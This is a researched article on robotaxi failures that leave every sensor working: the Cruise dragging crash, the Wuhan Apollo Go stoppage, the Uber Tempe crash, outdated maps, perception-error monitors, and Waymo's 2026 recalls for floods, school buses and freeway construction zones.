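Waymo's crash record suggests that a cautious system can still be safe overall. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that when Waymo's cars made mistakes that may have contributed to crashes, the cars were almost always too cautious. One car, for example, stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo still estimates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

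### The Cruise car that moved again

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned a technical review from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and a legal one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline:

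| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car begins to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 miles an hour |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | The car detects wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

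The car started moving again because its software selected the wrong response to the collision. Cruise (2023) told NHTSA that the software could either pull the car out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over can make sense after a light knock to the side, but not when someone is under the car.

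Exponent identified three errors behind the car's decision to move, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Koopman explains how the first two errors happened. The software classified a collision using the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The car had tracked the woman as she crossed the street, but it recognized her only intermittently after the first driver hit her. Just before the car hit her, its own body largely hid her from its lidar. The third error involved the car's map.

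Exponent found no hardware or software failure. A left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but did not identify them as part of a person.

Another automatic check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin, and the software treated the spin as a problem with the car's ability to move accurately. It slowed the car to a stop without detecting that someone was underneath. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

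The remote staff connected too late to prevent the second movement, which began a twentieth of a second after the first stop. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. The car would then need permission to move, and a remote stop command would not be enough. Requiring permission would also leave more cars standing in traffic. Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

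The crash also showed how much outsiders depend on the company for information. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash, according to the Quinn Emanuel review, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. In its first meetings with state and federal regulators, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging. Connection problems may have kept regulators from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

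Other companies' cars can make a similar mistake. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell right beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Zoox paused its driverless fleet and updated the software.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

At about 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving calls about robotaxis that had stopped on major roads and elevated highways, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At least 100 of the city's more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars stopped, according to *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* (Singh).

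Police reported no injuries, but several vehicles rear-ended the stopped cars, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that the car doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. It cites local media reports that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* describes one passenger who was stuck on an overpass among dump trucks for more than 90 minutes.

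Long waits are likely when many cars stop at once. Suppose a company has 20 recovery crews, and each needs 20 minutes to reach a car and move it. A single stranded car waits 20 minutes, but the last of 100 cars waits 100 minutes.

Police blamed a "system failure" without giving details, and accounts of the cause differ. According to 凤凰网科技, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk strategy of stopping in place. In 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an industry source also suspected an automatic self-check and compared the event to Waymo cars stalling in a San Francisco blackout. But an unnamed source cited by Carscoops said Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data.

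If the cars in Wuhan only lost their connection, they still had working sensors, brakes and steering, and could probably have driven to a safer place. By Bryant Walker Smith's standard, their driving systems failed even though the cars came to a stable stop. If engineers sent the command to stop, the incident was a fleet-wide stop that went wrong, and it is evidence of the dangers of stopping cars remotely.

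Apollo Go suspended service throughout Wuhan the next day. In April, three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and called for local self-reviews, and China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The freeze kept companies from adding cars, starting pilot projects or expanding to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Some cities resumed issuing permits after a safety review, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

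In August, Apollo Go returned to Wuhan's outer districts, where the roads are simpler. By early September, Baidu had still not published the cause of the stoppage, according to 金融科技日报.

凤凰网科技 reports that a mandatory national standard, whose final draft was ready in June, would require cars to use their onboard systems to handle a poor connection or a loss of remote assistance. This would address the problem if the cars lost their connection, but it would not prevent another mass stop if the company itself ordered it.

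## Which dangerous failures leave every sensor working?

Pony.ai's car shut down over a fault it did not have. In a silent failure, the car makes a dangerous error that its own checks do not detect, so the automatic stop never begins.

### Broken parts and inadequate designs

Separate standards cover broken parts and inadequate designs. ISO 26262, the source of the time budgets for faults, covers electronics that stop behaving as intended, and it assumes that the intended behavior is safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of systems that can be dangerous even without such faults.

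ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be in the specification, as when the designers never decided what the car should do at a flooded road, or in the performance, as when a detector often misses pedestrians in poor light. The weakness does no harm until the car meets a situation that exposes it, which the standard calls a triggering condition. ISO's examples of causes include software that cannot perceive the surroundings correctly, poor rules for combining data from several sensors, and unexpected decisions by the planning software. Maps also count if they can affect safety.

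A dead radar falls under ISO 26262. If the radar works but the software dismisses its echo from a parked fire truck as roadside clutter, the problem falls under ISO 21448. ISO concedes that an insufficiency like this could be called a systematic fault (a mistake built into every copy of a product), but it holds that the two need different countermeasures.

A fault monitor compares what a part does with what it is supposed to do, so it can detect a missing heartbeat signal or an impossible wheel speed. Checking whether the software has interpreted the road correctly would require knowing what is on the road, and the car's only sources for that are usually its own sensors, software and map. A wrong label for a traffic cone still arrives on time, in the right format and with a plausible size and position, so it passes every check.

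ISO 21448 allows for an automatic stop in such cases. Its definition of a fallback includes moving to a minimal risk condition after the car detects a functional insufficiency, but detecting the insufficiency is the hard part.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigated the crash, found that the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her:

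| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
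| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path using its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. A single position shows no movement, so it repeatedly treated the woman as stationary. When her class stayed the same for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was walking across. It never classified her as a pedestrian, the class for which it might have predicted a crossing away from a crosswalk.

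At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car had enough room to stop. It was 243 feet (74 meters) away and traveling at 44.8 miles an hour (20 m/s). The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², which would have stopped the car in about 29 meters. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the software finally placed the woman in the car's path, the car needed about 27 meters to stop and had about 22.

Uber had also programmed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. After that second, the system would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone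 and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a collision less severe. The investigators found no broken part, so both changes corrected the design.

### Why more sensors do not always help

Uber's car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her. Four tenths of a second later, the lidar detected an unknown object in the same place, and the software treated it as new, with no history or speed. The car lost the radar's estimate in sensor fusion, the step that combines data from all sensors into one list of objects. Uber's fusion rules prioritized some sensors over others and favored the most recent detection.

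When all the sensors depend on a shared step, errors in that step limit how much extra sensors can help. If lidar, radar and cameras each miss a pedestrian once in 100 encounters, and their misses are independent, all three miss her only once in a million. But if the software that interprets their combined data misreads her once in 1,000 encounters, the car as a whole also makes an error about once in 1,000, and a fourth sensor would hardly change that.

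A backup computer running the same software has the same limit. Given the same data, both computers will usually make the same mistake, so comparing their answers won't reveal it.

Separate software with a simpler job is more useful. A collision-avoidance system that only detects whether something solid is ahead does not have to identify it as a bicycle or a car. The Volvo in Tempe came with a factory system for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, but it was off during tests of Uber's system. Even a good system of this kind may not keep a car out of an empty lane that a road crew has closed, because there may be nothing solid ahead until the car reaches the workers.

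### How a map goes out of date

A car may enter a closed lane partly because its map shows the lane as open. Many driverless cars carry a high-definition map, which records the road in far more detail than a phone's navigation app. Uber's map included road markings, curbs, traffic signals, signs, slopes, curves and nearby buildings. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021), a study of how such maps become outdated, describes some that also hold speed limits and link each stop sign to the lanes it applies to. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that these maps are expensive to produce and even harder to maintain because people have to mark much of this detail by hand, to within centimeters.

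The map lets the car plan beyond the range of its sensors. A company can also use the mapped lanes to limit where the car may drive. Both uses depend on the map being right.

To use the map, the car has to know where it is on it. Satellite positioning gives a rough answer, typically within a few meters. The car then compares the features its sensors detect with those on the map and adjusts its estimated position until the two line up. In mathematical terms, it looks for the position *T* that minimizes

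Σ *w*ᵢ ‖*T*(*s*ᵢ) − *m*ᵢ‖²

Here *s*ᵢ is a feature the sensors detected, such as a point on a curb, and *T*(*s*ᵢ) is where that point would be on the map if the car were at position *T*. The matching point on the map is *m*ᵢ, and the weight *w*ᵢ is larger for points the car measured more precisely. In *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method with cameras. On average, their position estimates were off by 12 centimeters sideways and 59 centimeters along the road.

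Roadworks can make the map wrong without much affecting the car's ability to find its position. A crew may close a lane with cones or repaint its edges, but the buildings, the curbs and most of the signs stay where they were. If 95 of 100 features still match the map, the car can find its position from those and discard the other five as errors. This is the right way to find its position, but the five discarded features may be the only sign that the lane has moved.

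Du and colleagues found that outdated maps had little effect on position estimates in recordings from streets that had changed since they were mapped. The average sideways error was 12.5 centimeters when their software separated outdated map features from valid ones, and 16.3 centimeters when it did not. The average error along the road was larger but also changed little, from 63 centimeters with that step to 69 without it. A car can therefore estimate its distance from the edge of the road to within about 20 centimeters, on average, while its map is wrong about the lane. A monitor that checks only the quality of the position estimate would detect almost nothing unusual.

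Such changes are rare on any one street, but a fleet encounters them often. Lambert and Hays divided the maps of six US cities into squares 30 meters wide and looked at five months of driving. In Pittsburgh, up to 7 in 1,000 squares had a new lane layout or a crosswalk that had appeared or disappeared, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. They put the chance of meeting a changed square at about 1 in 18,000, or one for every 540 kilometers of city driving. These figures cover only permanent changes, which are far less frequent than temporary ones, often due to construction.

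### Detecting that the road has changed

A car can check its map against what its sensors detect, but it has to distinguish a real change from faded paint, a shadow or a parked truck that hides a marking. Du and colleagues built a system that sorts map features into current, outdated and new, and tested whether it could tell when a crosswalk had appeared or disappeared. It detected the change in 48.9 percent of the changed scenes and raised a false alarm in 34 percent of the unchanged ones.

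An alarm that went off at random in 34 percent of scenes would catch 34 percent of the changes, so the system provides a little information. An older method scored 40 percent on changed scenes and 68.2 percent on unchanged ones in the same test.

Lambert and Hays, who developed that older method, reported better results in their own test. Their neural network compared the view from the front camera with a picture of the map drawn from the same viewpoint. When the change was visible to the camera, one version was right in 67 percent of changed scenes and 78 percent of unchanged ones, while another was right in 72 percent and 74 percent. The 2025 figures are lower, but the tests differed too much to show that the technology has got worse.

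Real changes are so rare that Lambert and Hays trained their network on invented ones, such as a crosswalk deleted from the map. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points between validation and the final test on real changes. They concluded that such a model was still far from accurate enough to use in a car. Du and colleagues used the same recordings four years later, and *M3TR* (2024), another mapping study, calls them the largest public dataset of real map changes. Companies with large fleets have more data and may do better, but we can't tell from these public results.

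Combining reports from several cars helps detect changes. The survey *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) describes a lidar-based method whose F1 score, which reflects both missed changes and false alarms, improved by 14.46 percent when it used several drives past the same place instead of one. But the fleet benefits only after several cars have passed, and the first may already have driven into the roadworks.

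None of these rates applies directly to a lane closed for the night. Lambert and Hays deliberately left out cones, barriers and temporary lanes, reasoning that the car's ordinary object detection should handle them. That is difficult. *WorkIng* (2026), a collection of recordings from highway work zones, notes that driving systems usually assume stable lane markings, predictable signs and uniform traffic flow, none of which holds in work zones. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of path planning, adds that crews may shift the ramps and that workers and machines often stand in unusual places. It cites 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022.

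After detecting each cone, the car has to infer that the row closes a lane, work out which lane, and give the cones priority over a map that shows the lane as open.

A work-zone data feed can warn the car of a planned closure in advance. Road authorities publish the closure's location, times and affected lanes in machine-readable form, and the company then routes its cars around it. In the United States, the Work Zone Data Exchange provides a common format. Unlike an extra camera, a feed does not depend on the software that interprets the car's surroundings, so it can still be correct when that software makes a mistake.

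A feed relies on information from road crews and agencies. It may be wrong if a crew starts an hour early or closes a different lane, and it will usually miss an emergency repair until someone reports it. After Waymo's cars drove into planned freeway closures in Phoenix, the company's response included better advance information, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

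### Floods, school buses and smoke

A car can also detect a hazard correctly and still respond badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

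The technology news site The Next Web reports that the water swept the car into a creek and that the software had no rule requiring a stop for water in its path. If so, this was an insufficiency of specification in the sense of ISO 21448. The car detected the flood, but its design did not make it stop. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) describes another empty Waymo car stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either case.

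Waymo first responded by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. A car kept off roads likely to flood does not have to decide whether to stop for water, but this workaround depended on predicting where floods would occur. The Next Web reports that the restrictions did not prevent a further incident in Atlanta and that Waymo had no permanent fix at that point.

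A software update caused the problem behind Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The update, released on August 20, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

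In its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that the full sensor suite "remained fully functional" as the cars passed the buses. The company offered this as reassurance that the cars could still avoid a child in the road, and it knew of no collisions. Because the sensors were working, a check for broken ones would have found no fault.

Staff found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in the number of cars passing stopped school buses. Such a pattern is visible across many trips but hard to detect from inside one car. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected systems on November 17, about two months after the faulty version reached most of the fleet. By then, police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the problem.

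Zoox's July 2026 recall involved a failure of perception. On June 20, one of its empty robotaxis met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where the fire crew had not yet put out cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), and released an update on July 15.

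The robotaxi in the smoke stopped by itself, but only after it had entered the scene. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other event like it in its records. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall became public, the top US vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders.

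### Monitors that estimate when perception is wrong

Researchers are trying to build monitors that warn a car of its own mistakes. The monitors are trained to recognize patterns that tend to come with errors, though they have no more access to the right answer than the car does.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for software that detects objects in lidar data. The monitor reads the activity inside the detector's neural network over four successive frames and estimates the chance that the detector has missed something. The researchers tested the monitor on 6,019 frames of recorded city driving. In about 15 percent of those frames, the detector had missed or misplaced at least one vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian within a corridor 50 meters long and 11 meters wide ahead of the car.

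The false-alarm rate is the share of good frames in which the monitor wrongly raises an alarm. It rises steeply as the monitor catches more errors. The last column below follows from these rates and the 15 percent of frames with errors:

| Errors detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

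Even at the least sensitive of these settings, the monitor misses half of the errors and still raises a false alarm every two and a half seconds on average, at the recordings' rate of two frames a second. A car that stopped for each false alarm could not drive. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor alongside other evidence and do not present it as a safety mechanism on its own.

A better detector would make fewer errors but would not solve the false-alarm problem. If only one frame in 1,000 contained an error, and the monitor still caught half of them while raising false alarms on 24 percent of error-free frames, about one alarm in 480 would be correct. The test also counted any missed road user in the corridor, including many that posed no immediate danger, so these rates do not measure how well the monitor would predict crashes.

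Other monitors do better on different tasks. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied one system that draws a lane map as the car drives and another that plans the car's path. They scored each monitor by how often it rates a randomly chosen bad frame as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor scores 0.70.

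A monitor that used only the lane map's output scored 0.825 at identifying frames in which the mapped lanes were off by more than half a meter on average. A monitor for the path planner that used only the car's motion, driving command and planned path scored 0.924 at identifying plans with an average error of more than two meters. Data from inside the neural networks did not clearly improve either score. An independent monitor might therefore work without access to the driving software's internals.

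These scores leave many errors undetected. Even after Advani and colleagues discarded the 40 percent of lane maps that their monitor rated most risky, about 23 percent of the remaining maps had errors above the half-meter limit.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors for driving models that produce a planned path and an explanation in words of the reasoning behind it. Some versions of the monitor flagged five or six of nine unsafe plans but also 28 to 44 of 91 safe ones. Versions that used lane information caught more of the unsafe plans and flagged 18 to 38 of the safe ones. Nine unsafe plans are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. A monitor that got its lane information from an outdated map could also approve a path into a closed lane.

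For now, a car could combine such a monitor's warnings with other signs of trouble, and slow down or ask for remote assistance when several occur together. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake. A monitor for missed objects would not have helped much in San Antonio, where the car had already detected the water.

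## What happened when Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026?

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported no broken sensor or computer in any of these cases. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reports of injuries or deaths, but the cars drove at speed through places where people work on foot.

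Waymo had offered the public freeway rides only since November 2025. At the launch, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that crashes are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can differ there, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

### Six missed closures in Phoenix

According to the recall report Waymo later filed with NHTSA (number 26E035), the first event was on April 11, and five more followed on April 19. In each, a Waymo car failed to recognize a ramp-closure sign and drove past it into a construction zone that road authorities had planned in advance.

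Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. Waymo did not say how broad the restrictions were or when it lifted them, but its cars were on Bay Area freeways again by May 18.

Federal incident data gave little warning of the problem. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that by the time of the recall, NHTSA's data showed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone. The six events were apparently missing from the data, probably because the cars didn't hit anything.

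### Seven cars between the cones

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. One car was carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco.

Slade told Johns (2026, *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*) that they had been on Highway 101 for about five minutes when the car reached the construction zone. It tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade remembers shouts of "Stop Waymo".

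In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade put the speed at 70 miles an hour and said the car sped along the closed lane for roughly 20 seconds, toward what looked like trucks. He said "no one was picking up" on the company's support line. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighborhood. A Waymo representative then came on the line and asked whether the couple wanted to continue the trip, but they got out.

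The speed and duration are Slade's estimates. Waymo's filing doesn't give the speed or duration for any of the seven cars. At a steady 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 630 meters in 20 seconds.

### Did a remote operator step in?

News reports differ on this. Slade's posts are the earliest account. In one from May 19, reproduced by the car site Guessing Headlights, he wrote that just before the trouble started, "a remote operator or something came on board" and told the couple to keep their seatbelts on. The car then tried to merge and, when it could not, drove through the cones.

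SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that a remote operator had taken over the vehicle before the incident. Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* reports that an operator "reportedly intervened" and does not give a time. But according to CBS News, the couple "finally heard" from a Waymo representative after the car had pulled over.

The accounts are partly compatible. A voice may have spoken before the car crossed the cones, nobody may have answered while it sped down the closed lane, and a representative may have called afterward. But Slade's posts do not support the claim that somebody took over the car. His "or something" suggests he was unsure whether the voice belonged to a person, and a reminder about seatbelts could be a recording. Waymo's statement about the freeway pause does not mention a remote operator, and its filing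 does not describe one taking part in any of the events.

If a remote worker was already connected when the car failed to merge, they may have had a chance to keep it out of the closed lane. But if the voice was a recording, perhaps nobody at Waymo was watching until the car had left the freeway.

### The freeway halt and the recall

The Field Safety Committee met again on May 19 and restricted freeway driving until Waymo could find and address the root causes. The company then paused freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

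Waymo's Safety Board took up the issue on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all of those that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA described the remedy as still under development and the freeway restriction as the interim measure in its June 17 letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

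According to the amended report of July 2, Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and finished on June 29. It began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Freeway rides for the public returned on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

### The cause Waymo gave

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars entered the construction zones because they wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. The first is a planning mistake and the second is a perception mistake. Waymo did not say which mistake or mistakes each of the seven Bay Area cars made.

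Here is how the planning mistake could happen. Many planning programs give each possible path penalty points and choose the path with the fewest. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs hazards, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose staying in a crowded, merging lane gets 8 points for collision risk, while the closed lane gets 2 for collision risk and 5 for crossing a line of cones, 7 in total. The car would take the closed lane even though it had detected the cones.

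If engineers raise the cone penalty to 10, the closed lane's total penalty is 12 and the car stays where it is. But if the software does not recognize that the cones close the lane, it never applies the cone penalty, and the total is only 2. Changing the priorities cannot fix that, so Waymo needed to improve recognition too.

Slade's ride fits the planning explanation because the car tried to merge before it crossed the cones. Koopman reads the filing similarly and suggests that the cars may have used the closed road to get around backed-up traffic. Neither account rules out a recognition failure.

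The June software addressed both mistakes. It improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles there.

Waymo did not name an outdated map as a cause. But closure data mattered, particularly in Phoenix, where the authorities had planned the work. Waymo did not say whether it lacked the data or failed to act on it.

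Both rounds of fixes included better handling of planned closures. Scott Moura, a transportation researcher at UC Berkeley, told Johns that agencies working on highways already feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles.

### Koopman's criticism of quick fixes

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on April 11, with a process for quickly halting operations, instead of waiting for more incidents. He calls the April measures Waymo's third failed quick fix. Waymo had also tried short-term measures to stop its cars from driving into floods and passing stopped school buses, and in both cases more incidents and a recall followed.

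Koopman argues more broadly that restrictions of this kind are "hard to pull off in practice" because the company has to track changing real-world hazards. He notes that all three recalls came after prominent news stories, but concedes that this does not prove the stories caused them.

In a statement to CNBC quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Waymo said that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily, notified state and federal regulators, and chosen to file the recall. When it paused freeway rides in May, Waymo said that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

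At that rate, the cars would have passed about 380,000 construction zones between April 11 and May 18, or roughly 29,000 for each of the 13 events. But Waymo's figure also covers other roads, presumably including many city streets where a few cones stand beside an open lane, so it gives little indication of how often the cars handled a closed freeway lane correctly.

The April measures may have fixed the problem they addressed. The filing lists no more missed ramp closures in Phoenix after April 19, and the cars that entered closed lanes in May did so by crossing a line of cones. This partly defends Waymo, but it also supports Koopman's criticism, because the company returned to freeways after addressing only one way its cars could enter a construction zone.

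The more thorough June remedy did not end the problem either. Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the last three came three days after Waymo changed its cars' operating area to reduce their exposure to freeway closures.

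That makes 11 events in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. The fleet grew between the two periods and Waymo has not published its freeway mileage, so the rate per mile may have fallen. Still, when California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, it stressed that the November incidents came after corrective actions, according to CBS News.

Waymo filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of November, Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

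### Which stop could have helped?

No automatic stop prevented any of the 13 events. The car's self-checks look for broken parts, and Waymo reported none. The closest thing to an automatic safeguard is a feature of the June software that slows the car only if it detects signs of a construction zone.

A passenger may notice what the software misses. Slade saw the signs, the lights and the police, and realized within seconds that something was wrong. He told CBS News that he could not take the driver's seat or open the door, but did not say whether he had tried the cabin control for pulling over. An empty car has no passenger to notice a problem, and Waymo has not said how many of the 13 cars carried passengers.

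A remote stop also depends on how quickly someone notices. The table uses Slade's figures of 70 miles an hour and 20 seconds, with firm braking at 4 m/s². We assume the delays before braking. For a remote worker who is not yet connected, we allow five seconds to connect, five to understand the scene and one for the command to take effect.

| Who requests the stop | Braking begins | Car stops | Distance in the closed lane |
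|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Never | Car leaves the lane after 20 s | 630 m |
| Passenger | After 5 s | After 13 s | 280 m |
| Remote worker already watching | After 3 s | After 11 s | 220 m |
| Remote worker who must first connect | After 11 s | After 19 s | 470 m |

The distances are somewhat too long, because Slade's car needed time to reach 70 miles an hour. A remote worker who had to connect first would still have stopped the car only about a second before it left the lane anyway. Someone already watching could have cut the distance by about two thirds. In either case, the car would have stopped in a construction zone, where it would have been less dangerous to workers than at 70 miles an hour but might have blocked trucks.

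The best time for a remote stop was before the car crossed the cones. If it was moving at 5 m/s as it tried to merge, firm braking would have stopped it in about 3 meters. But a car hesitating in merging traffic looks much like any other car in a jam, so a remote worker would have had to recognize the closure and guess what the car was about to do.

Waymo sees a role for remote staff once a car is in the wrong place. According to the July 2 report, the company made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. The NHTSA version from June mentioned only "additional operational protocols". Waymo did not explain whether the changes included more staff, faster alerts, new commands or a remote stop. It also has not said whether remote assistance shortened any of the autumn events.

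Police were the first outsiders known to have noticed Slade's car, and they had to chase it. Officers had more success on November 6 with a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It tried to pass a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all lanes, and officers blocked it with their vehicles until it stayed back, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Blocking a car is much harder when it is traveling at 70 miles an hour among construction trucks.

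A fleet-wide stop would have prevented the most events. Keeping all of Waymo's driverless cars off freeways from April 20 would have prevented all seven May events. A halt straight after the first event on April 11 would have prevented 12 of the 13. Even on May 18, if Waymo had closed the freeways to its cars after the first one crossed the cones, it might have kept some of the other six out, depending on how far apart the events were.

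Such a halt does not require anyone to react within seconds or any car to brake in traffic. Unlike the narrower limits that Waymo tried on November 6, it also does not require knowing where the next closure will be. The main drawback is slower trips on city streets, or more trips in cars with human drivers, which Waymo estimates crash more often. On April 20, when Waymo knew of six events in one city and no collisions, a long halt in every city could have looked excessive.

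How long a halt lasts depends on who decides the problem is solved. Waymo made that decision itself in the spring and again in the summer, and both times its cars drove into closed lanes again. California's current ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its fixes work.

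## Can the people inside stop the car?

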